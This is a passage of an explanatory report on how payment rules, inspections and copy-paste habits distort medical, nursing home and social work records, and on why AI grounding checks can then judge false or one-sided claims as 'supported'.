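The revisions probably shifted the incentive to other parts of the note. The 1995 guidelines already measured decision making by the number of possible diagnoses or treatments, the amount of information the physician reviewed and the risk to the patient. Physicians were supposed to document other illnesses that raised the risk, and to record when they looked at a scan themselves instead of relying on a colleague's report. Physicians now have less reason to add a normal ear examination and more reason to mention a second illness or an old X-ray. A reader should know that such statements can affect the fee, though they may well be true.

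The old templates may also have stayed in use after the rules changed, since hospitals have to rewrite them. Physicians who learned to write long notes may go on doing so. Notes from before the change remain in the record in any case, and an AI that summarises ten years of someone's care will read them along with the newer ones.

### Nine physicians under observation

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency physicians' notes with what observers saw and heard the physicians do. The researchers recruited 12 fully licensed trainees who worked in the emergency departments of the same two teaching hospitals. Observers followed each trainee through ten patient visits at each hospital between 2016 and 2018, when the old counts still applied. The researchers told the trainees that this was a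 time-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients, because physicians who knew their notes were being checked might have changed how they worked or wrote.

Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, whom the researchers had trained and tested on a video examination. The other two were experienced emergency physicians from the research team. The observers went into the room with the trainee, marked each part of the physical examination on a checklist and recorded the conversation on two audio recorders. The median observation time per visit was 6.6 minutes.

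Whoever extracted the contents of a note had no access to the recording or checklist from that visit, and whoever extracted the contents of the recording had no access to the note, so that expectations about one would not influence the reading of the other. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers favored the trainees by assigning it so that the count from the conversation was as high as possible and the count from the note as low as possible.

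When the researchers revealed the study's purpose, three trainees withdrew over privacy concerns, which left nine physicians and 180 visits. The median note documented 14 symptom systems, but the median conversation covered five. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). These figures leave out three visits in which the patient could not answer questions properly.

The statement that all other systems were negative explains part of the gap. It appeared in 97 of 177 notes, and the researchers counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems that physicians had documented directly. Physicians who used the statement had discussed a median of five systems, compared with four for those who didn't, so it made the record longer but was not a sign of a shorter interview.

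For the physical examination, the researchers excluded 272 of 1,701 documented systems because their wording, such as "respirations unlabored", described nothing an observer could check. The observers confirmed 760 of the remaining 1,429 (53.2%).

These averages combine relevant and irrelevant findings, which differ greatly. The next table shows how many documented examinations the observers did not see, by the patient's complaint and body part.

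| Reason for the visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient came in with abdominal or genitourinary symptoms, observers had nearly always seen the documented examination of that region, but they usually had not seen the documented examination of the same patient's ears, nose and throat. Across the table, observers did not see 7 of 101 documented examinations of the region the patient complained about and 75 of 155 documented examinations of other regions. Some of the cells are very small, and Berdahl and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this kind of relevance analysis for measuring the accuracy of notes.

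The pattern is reassuring for the physician treating the patient that day, who loses little if the line about the ears is false, but less so for anyone who reuses the note. Suppose a patient's hearing gets worse on a new drug a year later, and her physician asks an AI whether her ears were normal before she started it. The AI finds "ears normal" in the note from a visit for stomach pain, and the grounding check returns "supported". The line was harmless filler in the original note, but it is now the main evidence about the state of her ears before the drug.

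### How far the figures can be trusted

Physicians may have done some of the work that the observers did not record. The undergraduate observers may have missed a quick look that only a physician would notice, and a trainee may have gone back to the bedside without an observer. The observers followed the trainees, but a supervising physician also signed the final note and could edit it after a separate examination. The 1997 guidelines also allowed other staff or the patient to fill in the symptom review on a form, which would not show up on a recording of the physician's conversation. All of this would make the notes look less accurate than they were. But physicians who know that someone is watching may examine patients more thoroughly than usual, which would make the notes look more accurate than they usually are.

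However, missed observations can't easily explain the effect of relevance. If the observers had been bad at spotting ear, nose and throat examinations, they should also have missed some in patients with ear, nose or throat complaints, but they saw all eight.

The results may not carry over to experienced physicians or other specialties. All nine trainees belonged to one training programme, and the three who withdrew may have written different notes from those who stayed. The 53.2% figure is therefore not a general estimate of how reliable examination findings are. The results do suggest that reliability can vary greatly within one note, depending on whether a finding was relevant to the visit.

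The study also does not prove that payment caused the unconfirmed text. Berdahl and colleagues did not collect billing levels and could not separate the effects of templates, drop-down menus and copying. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures would produce different notes, but each physician behaved much the same at both. Local pressure may matter little, or national rules and habits from training may outweigh it. Having a human scribe also made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination systems in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. Still, the payment rules are the most plausible reason why a note about stomach pain would list the ears, and Berdahl and colleagues recommend that payers stop rewarding long notes.

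### Diagnoses that raise the payment

Payment can also affect which illnesses a record contains. About half of the people in Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers arrange care in return for a fixed payment per member. Medicare pays more for members it expects to need costlier care, which is called risk adjustment. If the payment were the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them.

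HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report from the Inspector General of the US health department, explains the calculation. Medicare groups related diagnoses into categories and gives each category a number that reflects its expected cost. The payment for a member is then

payment = base rate × (factors for age, sex and similar traits + factors for diagnosis categories)

In an invented example, a plan has a base rate of $1,000 a month, and a member's risk score is the sum of 0.4 for her age and sex, 0.2 for diabetes and 0.3 for heart failure. Medicare pays the plan $900 a month for her. Without the heart failure diagnosis it would pay $600, even if she received the same care.

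A diagnosis counts only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it. For an outpatient visit, the condition must also have needed or affected the patient's care at that visit. Government auditors check the diagnoses that insurers submitted against the members' medical records. This is the same test as a grounding check, with the diagnosis as the claim and the medical record as the source. EY (2026) reports that CMS still plans to buy an AI tool to help the human coders who do these reviews.

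Such audits find large overpayments. For the 2023 fiscal year, CMS identified $12.7 billion in net overpayments for diagnoses that the records did not support, according to HHS OIG. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes audits of two plans that had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs, which led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

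But an auditor who finds the diagnosis in the record hasn't established that the patient has the disease. An insurer might send a nurse practitioner to a member's home. The member tells her that a doctor once mentioned a weak heart. Nobody examines his heart, but she records heart failure and advises him to eat less salt. The note documents a face-to-face visit, a diagnosis and some care for it, so an auditor might well accept it. An AI summary that lists heart failure would pass the grounding check for the same reason.

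### Looking for traces elsewhere

In its 2024 report, HHS OIG instead looked for diagnoses that appeared in a health risk assessment, or in an insurer's later chart review of that assessment, but in no other 2022 record of a visit, test, procedure or supply. A health risk assessment is a visit, often at home, at which a clinician asks about a member's health, risks and daily activities. In a chart review, the insurer or its contractor searches the medical record, sometimes with AI software, for diagnoses that the provider did not submit.

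Such diagnoses led to an estimated $7.5 billion in payments for 2023 and involved 1.7 million members. HHS OIG concluded that either the diagnoses were wrong or the members had not received care they needed for serious conditions.

Home assessments made up 13% of the assessment and chart review records but 46% of the money. Each one generated an average of $1,869, compared with $365 for an assessment in a clinic or other facility. A diagnosis of secondary hyperaldosteronism, in which another illness causes the body to make too much of a hormone that regulates salt, raised payments for 80,130 members. Of these members, 74% had received the diagnosis in a home assessment and 3% in a facility. HHS OIG also cites the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, which warned that home diagnoses may be less accurate because they often rely on what the member says or need equipment that the visitor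 doesn't have.

A diagnosis can also be added to the record after the visit. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and healthcare provider, agreed to pay $556 million to settle a federal case. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* calls this the largest Medicare Advantage fraud settlement so far. According to the Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted and urged physicians to add them to the notes of past visits. The government alleged that physicians often did this months later, sometimes more than a year later, and that many of the diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit. It also alleged that Kaiser set targets for physicians and tied bonuses to meeting them.

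These remain allegations, and no court has found Kaiser liable. If they are accurate, they pose a serious problem for a grounding check. The added diagnosis is in the visit note, so a claim such as "the physician assessed her kidney disease in March" might be judged "supported", even though the physician added the diagnosis the following January. A checker could detect this only from the date of the addition.

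### The insurers' defence

Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. The company says it settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of a trial, and that the case concerned how to interpret documentation requirements, not the quality of care (Associated Press, *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud*, 2026). Kaiser Permanente (2022) had described its practices as good-faith interpretations of the rules.

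AHIP, the insurers' trade association, criticizes the Inspector General's method in *Flawed OIG Report Paints Misleading Picture of HRAs in Medicare Advantage* (2024). It says the Inspector General did not review the medical records behind the diagnoses or document a single wrong code, as CMS itself pointed out. It also says that every diagnosis must already come from a face-to-face visit and appear in the medical record, and that every plan is subject to audit. AHIP adds that payments linked to home assessments are less than 1% of the total, and that the visits catch chronic illnesses early and reach vulnerable people.

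AHIP is right that a diagnosis without follow-up is not necessarily false. A member may have a real illness and see nobody about it for a year, as HHS OIG expressly acknowledged. AHIP's argument about documentation is weaker. If a visitor recorded heart failure based on a conversation, a reviewer will find heart failure in her note. A heart ultrasound or a prescription would be better evidence of whether the member has the disease, and HHS OIG's search for other services came closer to that than a review of the assessment alone would have. The share of spending is also a poor guide to how many records are affected, since 1.7 million people are roughly one in twenty members.

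### The rules in 2026

In April 2026, CMS decided that diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews will no longer count towards payments for 2027, except for people who switch insurers. RISE's *CMS releases final rate notice* explains that an unlinked diagnosis is one the insurer has not tied to a specific medical encounter. AHIP (2026) supported limits on these diagnoses but objected to the combined effect of that year's changes on funding.

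The exclusion does not cover chart reviews that an insurer links to a home assessment, which were among the HHS Inspector General's main concerns. The Inspector General's office still lists all three of its new recommendations as unimplemented. CMS had rejected two of them, which called for further restrictions on diagnoses found only through home assessments and for audits targeting those diagnoses.

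On 16 November 2026, CMS also proposed changes to the audits that compare diagnoses with records. It expects the changes to recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). They are part of a larger anti-fraud package that would require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). CMS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the proposals are not final. Stricter audits should remove more diagnoses that the record doesn't support, but they will also give insurers a stronger reason to make sure that records support the diagnoses they submit.

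### Signs of payment-driven text

A reader can often recognise text that somebody wrote for a payer, although none of the signs below proves that an entry is false.

| Sign | Why payment might explain it | What would make the entry more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal findings for many body parts unrelated to the complaint | The old rules counted systems | A specific detail, or a reason to examine that part |
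| "All other systems negative" | The phrase completed a symptom review | A recording, or a form the patient filled in |
| More questions and examinations than the visit had time for | A template adds text without adding minutes | Time stamps that show a longer visit |
| A list of other illnesses or reviewed documents with no effect on the plan | Complex decisions can raise the level | A changed dose, a new test or a referral |
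| A serious diagnosis that appears only in a home assessment or chart review | The diagnosis raises the insurer's payment | A test result, treatment or specialist's letter |
| A diagnosis that someone added long after the visit | The insurer may have asked for it | Evidence from the time of the visit |

The signs that an entry was written for payment depend on the payer. In a country where physicians earn a salary, a long list of normal findings may reflect fear of a lawsuit more than billing. A nursing home's payer may pay more when records describe how much help a resident needs. Whoever runs the check should ask the billing department which entries change a payment and by how much, then compare a few dozen of those entries with test results and prescriptions.

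Details that brought the writer no extra money, like the care assistant's remark about the sore hip, deserve more trust. If a physician treating a sprained ankle writes "small scar behind left ear, patient says from a childhood fall", she almost certainly looked behind the ear. She may not have looked if the note says only "ears normal".

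## Records written for inspectors, courts and complaints

Staff write care records knowing that some readers use them to judge the people who wrote them. An inspector reads a nursing home's charts to decide whether the home is safe, and a coroner reads a ward's notes to find out how a patient died. A family court may read a social worker's assessment before it decides where a child will live.

Staff who expect inspectors, courts or complainants to read a record may distort it in three ways. They may record care that nobody gave, and a grounding check then returns "supported" for a false claim. They may leave out an event that counts against the institution. If an AI mentions the event, the check returns "not addressed". If someone has ticked "none" on a form, the check supports the claim that nothing happened. Staff may also word a note to make a decision look justified. The events in the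 note may all be real, but the check treats the writer's judgement of them as fact.

### Care that nobody gave

American nursing homes must show inspectors that they give the care the rules require, but their funding may not cover it. Schnelle, Bates-Jensen and colleagues argue in *Accuracy of nursing home medical record information about care-process delivery* (2004) that this gap largely explains why inaccurate records are so common. If assistants can't turn every resident on time, an accurate log is evidence against the home, so the home has little reason to make its logs more accurate. Inspectors who judge care mainly from charts make this worse by giving homes a reason to put effort into documenting care instead of delivering it.

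A false log also hides problems from the nursing home's own managers, who see every box ticked and conclude that nothing needs fixing. Schnelle, Osterweil and Simmons (2005), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Home Care and Medical-Record Accuracy*, write that such records support "an illusion of care consistent with regulations". They want inspectors and quality staff to observe care directly using a standard method, and they criticise the observation methods of the time as unscientific.

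Hansen and Fossum (2016), in *Nursing documentation of pressure ulcers in nursing homes*, compared records with examinations of 155 residents in five Norwegian homes in early 2013. Pressure ulcers, or pressure sores, are wounds caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. Ward nurses, after two hours of training, examined the residents' skin and noted any special mattress, cushion or routine for changing their position. A researcher separately searched the last three months of each resident's notes and care plans for the same information.

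The records showed a pressure ulcer for 38 residents and the examinations found one in 33, but only 18 residents were in both groups. Another 20 had an ulcer in their notes that the nurse did not find, and 15 had an ulcer that their notes did not mention. If an AI had used these notes to answer whether each resident had a pressure ulcer, a grounding check would have supported "yes" for 38 residents, but the examinations confirmed it for fewer than half of them.

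Some of the 20 ulcers had probably healed, since the notes went back three months. The nurses may also have missed or played down some ulcers, because ulcers suggest poor care and the nurses were examining residents of their own wards. Hansen and Fossum acknowledge this risk, but point out that the examinations found about as many ulcers as studies of other nursing homes. They also cite an earlier Swedish hospital study by Gunningberg and Ehrenberg in which the records were much less complete. Those records showed pressure ulcers in 14.3% of patients, while skin examinations found them in 33.3%.

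The Norwegian results for prevention are more surprising.

| Preventive measure | Residents with usable data | Had the measure | Had it in their records too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-relieving mattress | 146 | 59 | 10 |
| Pressure-relieving chair cushion | 126 | 44 | 2 |
| Routine for repositioning in bed | 140 | 23 | 5 |
| Routine for repositioning in a chair | 118 | 10 | 0 |

Staff recorded far less prevention than the residents received, whereas we would expect them to have recorded more than that if they had written mainly to impress an inspector. They mentioned a special mattress in only 13 records, and the examinations confirmed ten of those, so at most three of the entries were wrong.

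This is compatible with what Schnelle and colleagues found, because the two findings concern different kinds of care. Anyone who enters the room can see a mattress. The examining nurses could note that a resident had a repositioning routine, but not whether somebody had followed it at two that morning. Staff are more likely to record care falsely when the rules require the care at fixed times, the log has a space for each time and nobody else is watching.

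### Checks that staff logged but did not make

Safety checks on psychiatric wards meet all three conditions. Staff look in on patients who may harm themselves, often every 15 minutes, and log each check. The BBC's *Staff skipped checks and said a vulnerable young woman was safe* describes an inquest that compared one such log with CCTV footage. The inquest concerned Cerys Lupton-Jones, a 22-year-old student nurse who was a patient on a Manchester ward in May 2022.

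According to the log, Lupton-Jones was in her bedspace at 14:45, but the footage showed her going out to the garden at 14:42. At 14:54 she went into a toilet and closed the door. The support worker responsible for the checks wrote that he had seen her at 15:00 "along the corridor, looking flat-faced", and then went on his break. The colleague who took over got no verbal handover, and it appeared from the log that somebody had just seen the patient. The colleague looked for her at 15:15 and found her at 15:19, 25 minutes after she had closed the door. Lupton-Jones died in hospital five days later.

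The support worker admitted at the inquest that he had falsified the entry. He said other staff had shown him how to record a check every 15 minutes even if he had not made it at that time. The coroner found a culture of falsifying records on the ward and concluded that neglect had contributed to her death.

If someone had asked an AI at 15:10 when staff last saw this patient, it would have answered 15:00, and a grounding check would have supported the answer. The usual signs of a trustworthy entry would not have helped much. The entry included a specific detail, the look on her face, but the worker had a reason to include it because it helped to show that he had seen her. A colleague was about to rely on the log, which normally encourages care, but she could not have noticed the error until she looked for the patient herself. A reader could not safely treat the log's other entries as confirmation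 either, because staff had learned the habit from one another.

BBC's *Edenfield Centre* reports another such case at the trust that ran the ward. An inquest into the death of Rowan Thompson, an 18-year-old patient who died in October 2020, found that staff had falsified observation records.

The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023, is hearing similar evidence. Its *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (July 2026) lists falsified observation records among the failings that bereaved families describe. It also outlines evidence from Dawn Low, a reporter who worked undercover as a healthcare assistant on Essex wards for two months in 2022. She doubted that staff had made some of the checks they logged. She also reported that patient records were inaccurate or copied, and that some agency staff slept when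 they were supposed to be watching patients. Deborah Coles, who runs the charity Inquest, told the inquiry that falsification of safety records was "well known within the Essex context" (The Independent's *Mental health deaths inquiry hears about 'denial and defensiveness'*).

This is evidence to the inquiry, which has not yet made findings about it. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026), the chair said in October that she would make interim recommendations if she identified issues that might urgently endanger patients. Inquests and inquiries examine cases in which something went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all logged checks are false. They do show that false entries occur on wards where a patient's life may depend on the log, and that a whole team can adopt the practice. A sample of logs from one ward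 may therefore be a poor guide to logs on another.

### Falls missing from the form

Finding an event that staff left out is harder than disproving one they recorded, because there is no entry to start from. Investigators at the US health department started from hospital bills instead in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025). They searched Medicare hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for admissions after a fall with a major injury, such as a broken bone or bleeding around the brain. They identified the patients who had come from a nursing home by looking for homes that had discharged the same person within a day of the admission.

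A nursing home that sends a resident to hospital must complete a discharge version of the Minimum Data Set, the standard assessment form. One item asks how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. If the home learns only later how serious a fall was, it is supposed to correct the form. The investigators matched 42,236 serious falls to these forms and found that 18,369 (43%) were missing from that item. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* had found that agencies left out 55% of such falls among patients receiving care at home.

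The investigators counted a fall as missing whenever the form did not record at least one fall with major injury, so a fall recorded with only a minor injury also counted as missing. Either way, if the home entered zero for falls with major injury, a grounding check will support the claim "she has had no falls with major injury", even though the hospital was treating her broken hip.

How much this matters depends on which resident the claim is about. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) reports 3.2 million Medicare-enrolled nursing home residents. The unreported falls affected at most 0.6% of them, so for a resident chosen at random, a zero on the form is very likely to be right about falls of this kind. But 43% of the falls that put a resident in hospital were missing from the form. People mostly ask about falls when they have a reason to, such as a resident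 coming back from hospital in pain. A vendor could truthfully report that the item is over 99% accurate across all residents, but the figure would be of little use to that resident's doctor.

### Ratings based on what homes report

Nursing homes have a reason not to report falls. The government's Care Compare website publishes the share of each home's long-stay residents who had a fall with major injury, which counts towards the home's rating of one to five stars. Families use the site to choose a home, and Medicare also plans to link some of its payments to the measure. But the government calculates the share from forms that the homes fill in themselves, so a home can improve its published rate either by preventing falls or by leaving them off the form.

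The investigators compared how often different groups of homes and residents had unreported falls.

| Comparison | Higher share unreported | Lower share unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Home's published fall rate | 0–2%: almost two-thirds | 5% or more: about one-third |
| Resident's length of stay | Up to 100 days: 54% | Over 100 days: 27% |
| Location | Not rural: 48% | Rural: 31% |
| Ownership | For-profit: 45% | Government: 33% |
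| Organisation | Part of a chain: 45% | Independent: 41% |
| Star rating | Five stars: 45% | One star: 43% |

The homes that looked safest on the website were the least likely to report a serious fall. One large home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three. It had five stars and a published rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, so anyone who chose it for its low rate was misled by the unreported falls.

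The comparison by published fall rate, however, is weak evidence about motives. The published rate comes from the reports, so a home that leaves many falls out of its reports for any reason, including carelessness, will tend to have a low rate. The ownership figures fit the idea that commercial pressure matters, but profit-making homes may also differ in other ways, such as where they are or how many short-stay residents they take.

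The difference by length of stay is evidence against the idea that homes left out falls mainly to protect their stars. Care Compare publishes fall rates for both short Medicare stays and long stays, but only the long-stay rate counts towards the stars. Homes protecting their stars should therefore have left out more falls by long-stay residents, but they left out half as many, as a share of the total. A more ordinary explanation may be that homes hear less about short-stay residents after they leave. If a hospital X-ray finds a fracture and the resident never returns, the home may not find out, or may not bother to reopen the form.

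The HHS Office of Inspector General did not investigate why homes failed to report falls, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right. It may also have missed falls that hospitals coded incorrectly, and it covered only falls that led to a hospital stay. The omission is a problem for anyone running a grounding check, whether or not the home intended it. The reason matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because training helps staff who don't understand the form but will do little to stop a manager who deliberately leaves falls out.

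Institutions may also have a reason to clear away existing reports. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS manager says trust wanted 4,000 reports 'gone'* reports that Brian O'Donnell, a senior clinical manager in Essex, testified to the Lampard Inquiry that he was told 4,000 unresolved patient safety reports needed to be "gone" while the inquiry was under way. He accused the trust of a cover-up. The trust says it takes all reports seriously. Such an instruction might mean that staff should work through a backlog quickly or close reports without investigating them, and the inquiry has not ruled on it. In either case, an AI that summarised only the open reports would miss the closed ones.

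### "The mother failed to engage"

A note that neither invents nor omits events can still mislead if the writer chooses words that make a decision look right. Social work notes are especially prone to this because social workers so often have to use them to justify intruding into a family, or not intruding.

In this invented case, a social worker has five weeks to assess a six-year-old boy who keeps missing school. Her managers count how many assessments the team finishes on time. The table compares her log of contacts with what happened.

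| Entry in the contact log | Event |
|---|---|
| "Appointment letter sent, no response" | The letter went to a flat the mother had left in January |
| "Phoned, no reply" | The worker rang at eleven in the morning, when the mother was at work |
| "Home visit, mother unwilling to talk" | The mother was leaving for work and asked for an evening visit, which the team doesn't offer |
| "School meeting, mother left early" | The mother came, heard a teacher describe her son as neglected, and walked out after ten minutes |

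Three of the four entries are accurate but incomplete. The fourth, "unwilling to talk", is an exaggeration, since the mother had offered to talk at another time. In the fifth week the social worker writes in her assessment, "The mother failed to engage." This sentence explains why the assessment has so little from the mother in it, attributes that to the mother, and gives a reason to move the case to a more formal stage. It also lets the worker meet her deadline. The worker may well believe it, since all four entries seem to show the same thing.

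A year later, another social worker takes over the case and asks an AI for a summary. The AI writes that the mother failed to engage with the assessment. The grounding check finds the same sentence in the record and returns "supported". If the judge model also sees the contact log, it will probably be more confident, because the unanswered letter, the unanswered call, the refusal and the early exit all seem to fit the claim. The check has confirmed only that a social worker wrote the sentence, but the new social worker will read it as a fact about the mother.

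The claim has four parts that the check does not separate: the service tried to contact the mother, its messages reached her, she was able to respond at the times it offered, and she chose not to. The record supports the first part well. It doesn't show whether the letter arrived or whether she could have taken the call, and she did respond twice. "The service failed to find a time when she was free" would fit most of the same events, but it would be unusual for a service to write that about itself.

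The opposite judgement can be just as convenient. If the team is overloaded and the manager wants to close cases, "mother is engaging well" may be based on two short visits and a polite phone call. An AI would repeat that judgement too, and the error could leave a child in danger.

Social workers should record their judgements as well as events, because a reader with only a list of dates and missed calls might not see the pattern. An experienced worker may be right that a parent is avoiding her, and a parent who keeps strangers away from a child may be hiding something serious. The record should present such a judgement as the view of a named person at a certain time, next to the contacts it is based on. A summary does harm when it keeps the judgement but leaves out who made it and the contacts behind it.

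A checker can often spot such claims by asking whether two people who watched the same events might reasonably have described them differently. They would agree that the mother left the meeting after ten minutes, but they could easily disagree about whether she "failed to engage", "stormed out" or "became distressed". Health records use similar wording, such as "refused medication", "non-compliant" and "attention-seeking". A patient recorded as having "refused" a tablet may have asked what it was for and got no answer.

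Decisions about risk need particular care because the written reasons for them may matter later in court. Low also reported that Essex wards had lowered some patients' observation levels, and that she had not seen the reasoning or the risk assessment behind this. In the Manchester case, the duty nurse told the inquest that she had not increased the checks after an earlier incident that afternoon because she did not want the patient to feel punished. The coroner found a gross failure to provide basic medical attention. If a nurse writes a reason like this in the notes, a grounding check can confirm that it is there, but not whether she had it in mind when she made the decision or whether it was a good reason.

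People sometimes falsify records as well as wording them carefully. Sir Rob Behrens, a former health service ombudsman for England, told the Lampard Inquiry about Matthew Leahy, a 20-year-old patient who died in Essex in 2012. The ombudsman's office had found 19 instances of maladministration in his case, including a falsified care plan (BBC's *'The NHS at its worst', ex-ombudsman tells inquiry*). Even a genuine care plan is awkward to use in a grounding check, because it sets out what staff intended to do. According to the Lampard Inquiry's opening statement, Louise Borton, a nurse who has managed wards in Essex, was to give evidence that staff often treated care plans as an administrative requirement. The check should catch an AI that changes "staff will review his risk daily" to "staff reviewed his risk daily". But if the AI correctly reports that the patient had a plan for daily reviews,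 the claim may pass even if nobody looked at the plan again.

### Writing things down "just in case"

Physicians also write with complaints in mind. Albers, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, interviewed 13 physicians who work in Dutch nursing homes, two of them still in training, about why and how they keep records. They often said they wanted to be able to justify themselves if something went wrong or somebody complained. "You do write down a lot just in case", one of them said. Some also had to record information for others, such as the time they spent on each rehabilitation patient, which secures funding, or what the Dutch law on involuntary care requires.

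But the main reasons the physicians gave for keeping records were looking after their patients and making sure that others could take over. One said that a successor would need to know what had been done if the physician drove into a tree tomorrow. Another wanted to be able to look up the considerations behind a decision.

The same sentence can guide care and protect the person who wrote it. Suppose a physician writes, "Discussed hospital admission with daughter, who prefers that her father stay here." The night doctor who reads this knows not to call an ambulance without good reason. The entry also protects the physician if the daughter later complains that nobody offered to send her father to hospital. A reader can't sort such entries into honest and defensive ones, and shouldn't assume that an entry is false because it would be useful in a dispute. The physician has a reason to be accurate,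 since the daughter could contradict her.

Defensive writing probably affects emphasis more than accuracy. The physician will carefully record that she offered the admission, but she may not mention that she was in a hurry or that the daughter seemed not to understand the choice. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked physicians about their motives and did not compare their notes with events. Thirteen volunteers are also too few to show how common the motive is among nursing home physicians.

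### What scrutiny adds to a record

Legal duties and inspections also put a lot of true information into records. Homes must assess every resident on a standard form, and without that rule nobody would have written down many of the falls that homes did report. The investigators could find the missing falls only because homes had to file the form and hospitals had to file claims. A physician who expects questions may write down her reasons for a decision, which helps the next physician even if nobody complains.

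Better oversight may also make the forms more accurate. Nursing homes in South Dakota left out 21% of serious falls, while those in Washington, DC, left out 64%. The HHS Office of Inspector General suggests that some states may train or inspect homes in ways that improve reporting. It did not test this, and South Dakota's many rural homes could explain part of the difference. Still, the size of the gap suggests that many homes could report far more falls than they do.

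Not every inaccurate entry is a lie, either. The examinations in the Norwegian homes found 119 mattresses, cushions and repositioning routines that were missing from residents' records. Recording them would have made the homes look better, so nobody had a reason to leave them out deliberately. Hansen and Fossum think that staff may have lacked the time, skills or knowledge to keep records up to date, and that nurses often told each other things at handover instead of writing them down. Even the false check in Manchester was partly a practice the worker had learned from his colleagues, though this does not excuse it.

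Mistakes from haste or ignorance can favour or harm the writer or the institution, and a random sample of entries will give a fair idea of how common these mistakes are. Deliberate errors mostly favour the writer or the institution, and will be concentrated in entries that an inspector counts, that nobody else can easily contradict, or that staff wrote after something went wrong. A check of 200 random entries could easily miss deliberate errors, because most entries in a care record are about breakfast, tablets and sleep.

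A second document from the same institution is only a limited safeguard. CMS has started a programme in which auditors compare some answers on the assessment form with the home's own medical records. The auditors will catch a fall that the home described in its nursing notes and then forgot to enter on the form, but not one that it left out of both.

Hospital claims are a better test because the hospital has no reason to protect the home's rating. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that CMS published specifications in November 2025 for new fall measures that use claims as well as the homes' forms. The office's website still lists both recommendations from the falls study as unimplemented. If the new measures come into use, a home will gain much less by leaving a broken hip off the form, because the hospital's bill will still show it.

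## Copied notes that look like agreement

Matching entries within one patient's record often have a single origin, unlike a hospital's bill and a nursing home's form, which have different authors. For example, a physician types a sentence on Monday, and busy colleagues paste it into their own notes. By Friday it appears five times under three names, and a reader who counts the notes could mistake the copies for agreement among three people.

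### How staff save time

Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at an American medical centre for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. Staff there could paste a passage into a new note, or carry a whole earlier note forward and edit it. One faculty member called these tools "a survival mechanism", and another thought trainees could not possibly do without them.

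There are good reasons to copy. A hospital patient needs a new progress note every day, and most of the information stays the same from one day to the next. Retyping a long history takes time and introduces mistakes, while pasting a radiology report keeps the radiologist's exact words. But interviewees admitted that they sometimes forgot to update copied text, especially on hectic days, and that staff copied other people's text without verifying it.

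Record software can also import the patient's medication list into each new note automatically, as Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*. This saves a physician from transcribing twenty drugs, but a drug that the patient no longer takes will appear in every new note until someone removes it from the list.

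Staff also write notes late, often because they put the patient first. A nurse whose patient is bleeding should treat the bleeding before writing about it. By the end of the shift she has to reconstruct the day from memory, and the previous note is a convenient aid. Her note is time-stamped hours after the events it describes, so it can look newer than a colleague's entry that is more up to date.

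*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,127 progress notes from an American intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of copied text in trainee physicians' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. When trainees had more notes to write in a day, they typed a smaller share of the text and relied more on templates. The link between busy days and copying was much weaker, so habit probably matters as well as time pressure.

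### Half of all words

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured copying in all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced from 2015 to 2020, which covered almost two million patients. Of the 33 billion words in those notes, 50.1% duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Note writers repeated their own text in 54.1% of the duplicated material and other people's in 45.9%. The duplicated share grew from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

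Their software checked every run of ten adjacent words in each note. If the same run had already appeared in that patient's record, it marked all ten words as duplicated. Chance matches of this length are rare. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, used a different method on another hospital's notes and found that 29% of the words aligned in a typical pair of notes about the same patient. The figure was 2.9% for notes about two different patients, even though all the patients had the same chronic disease.

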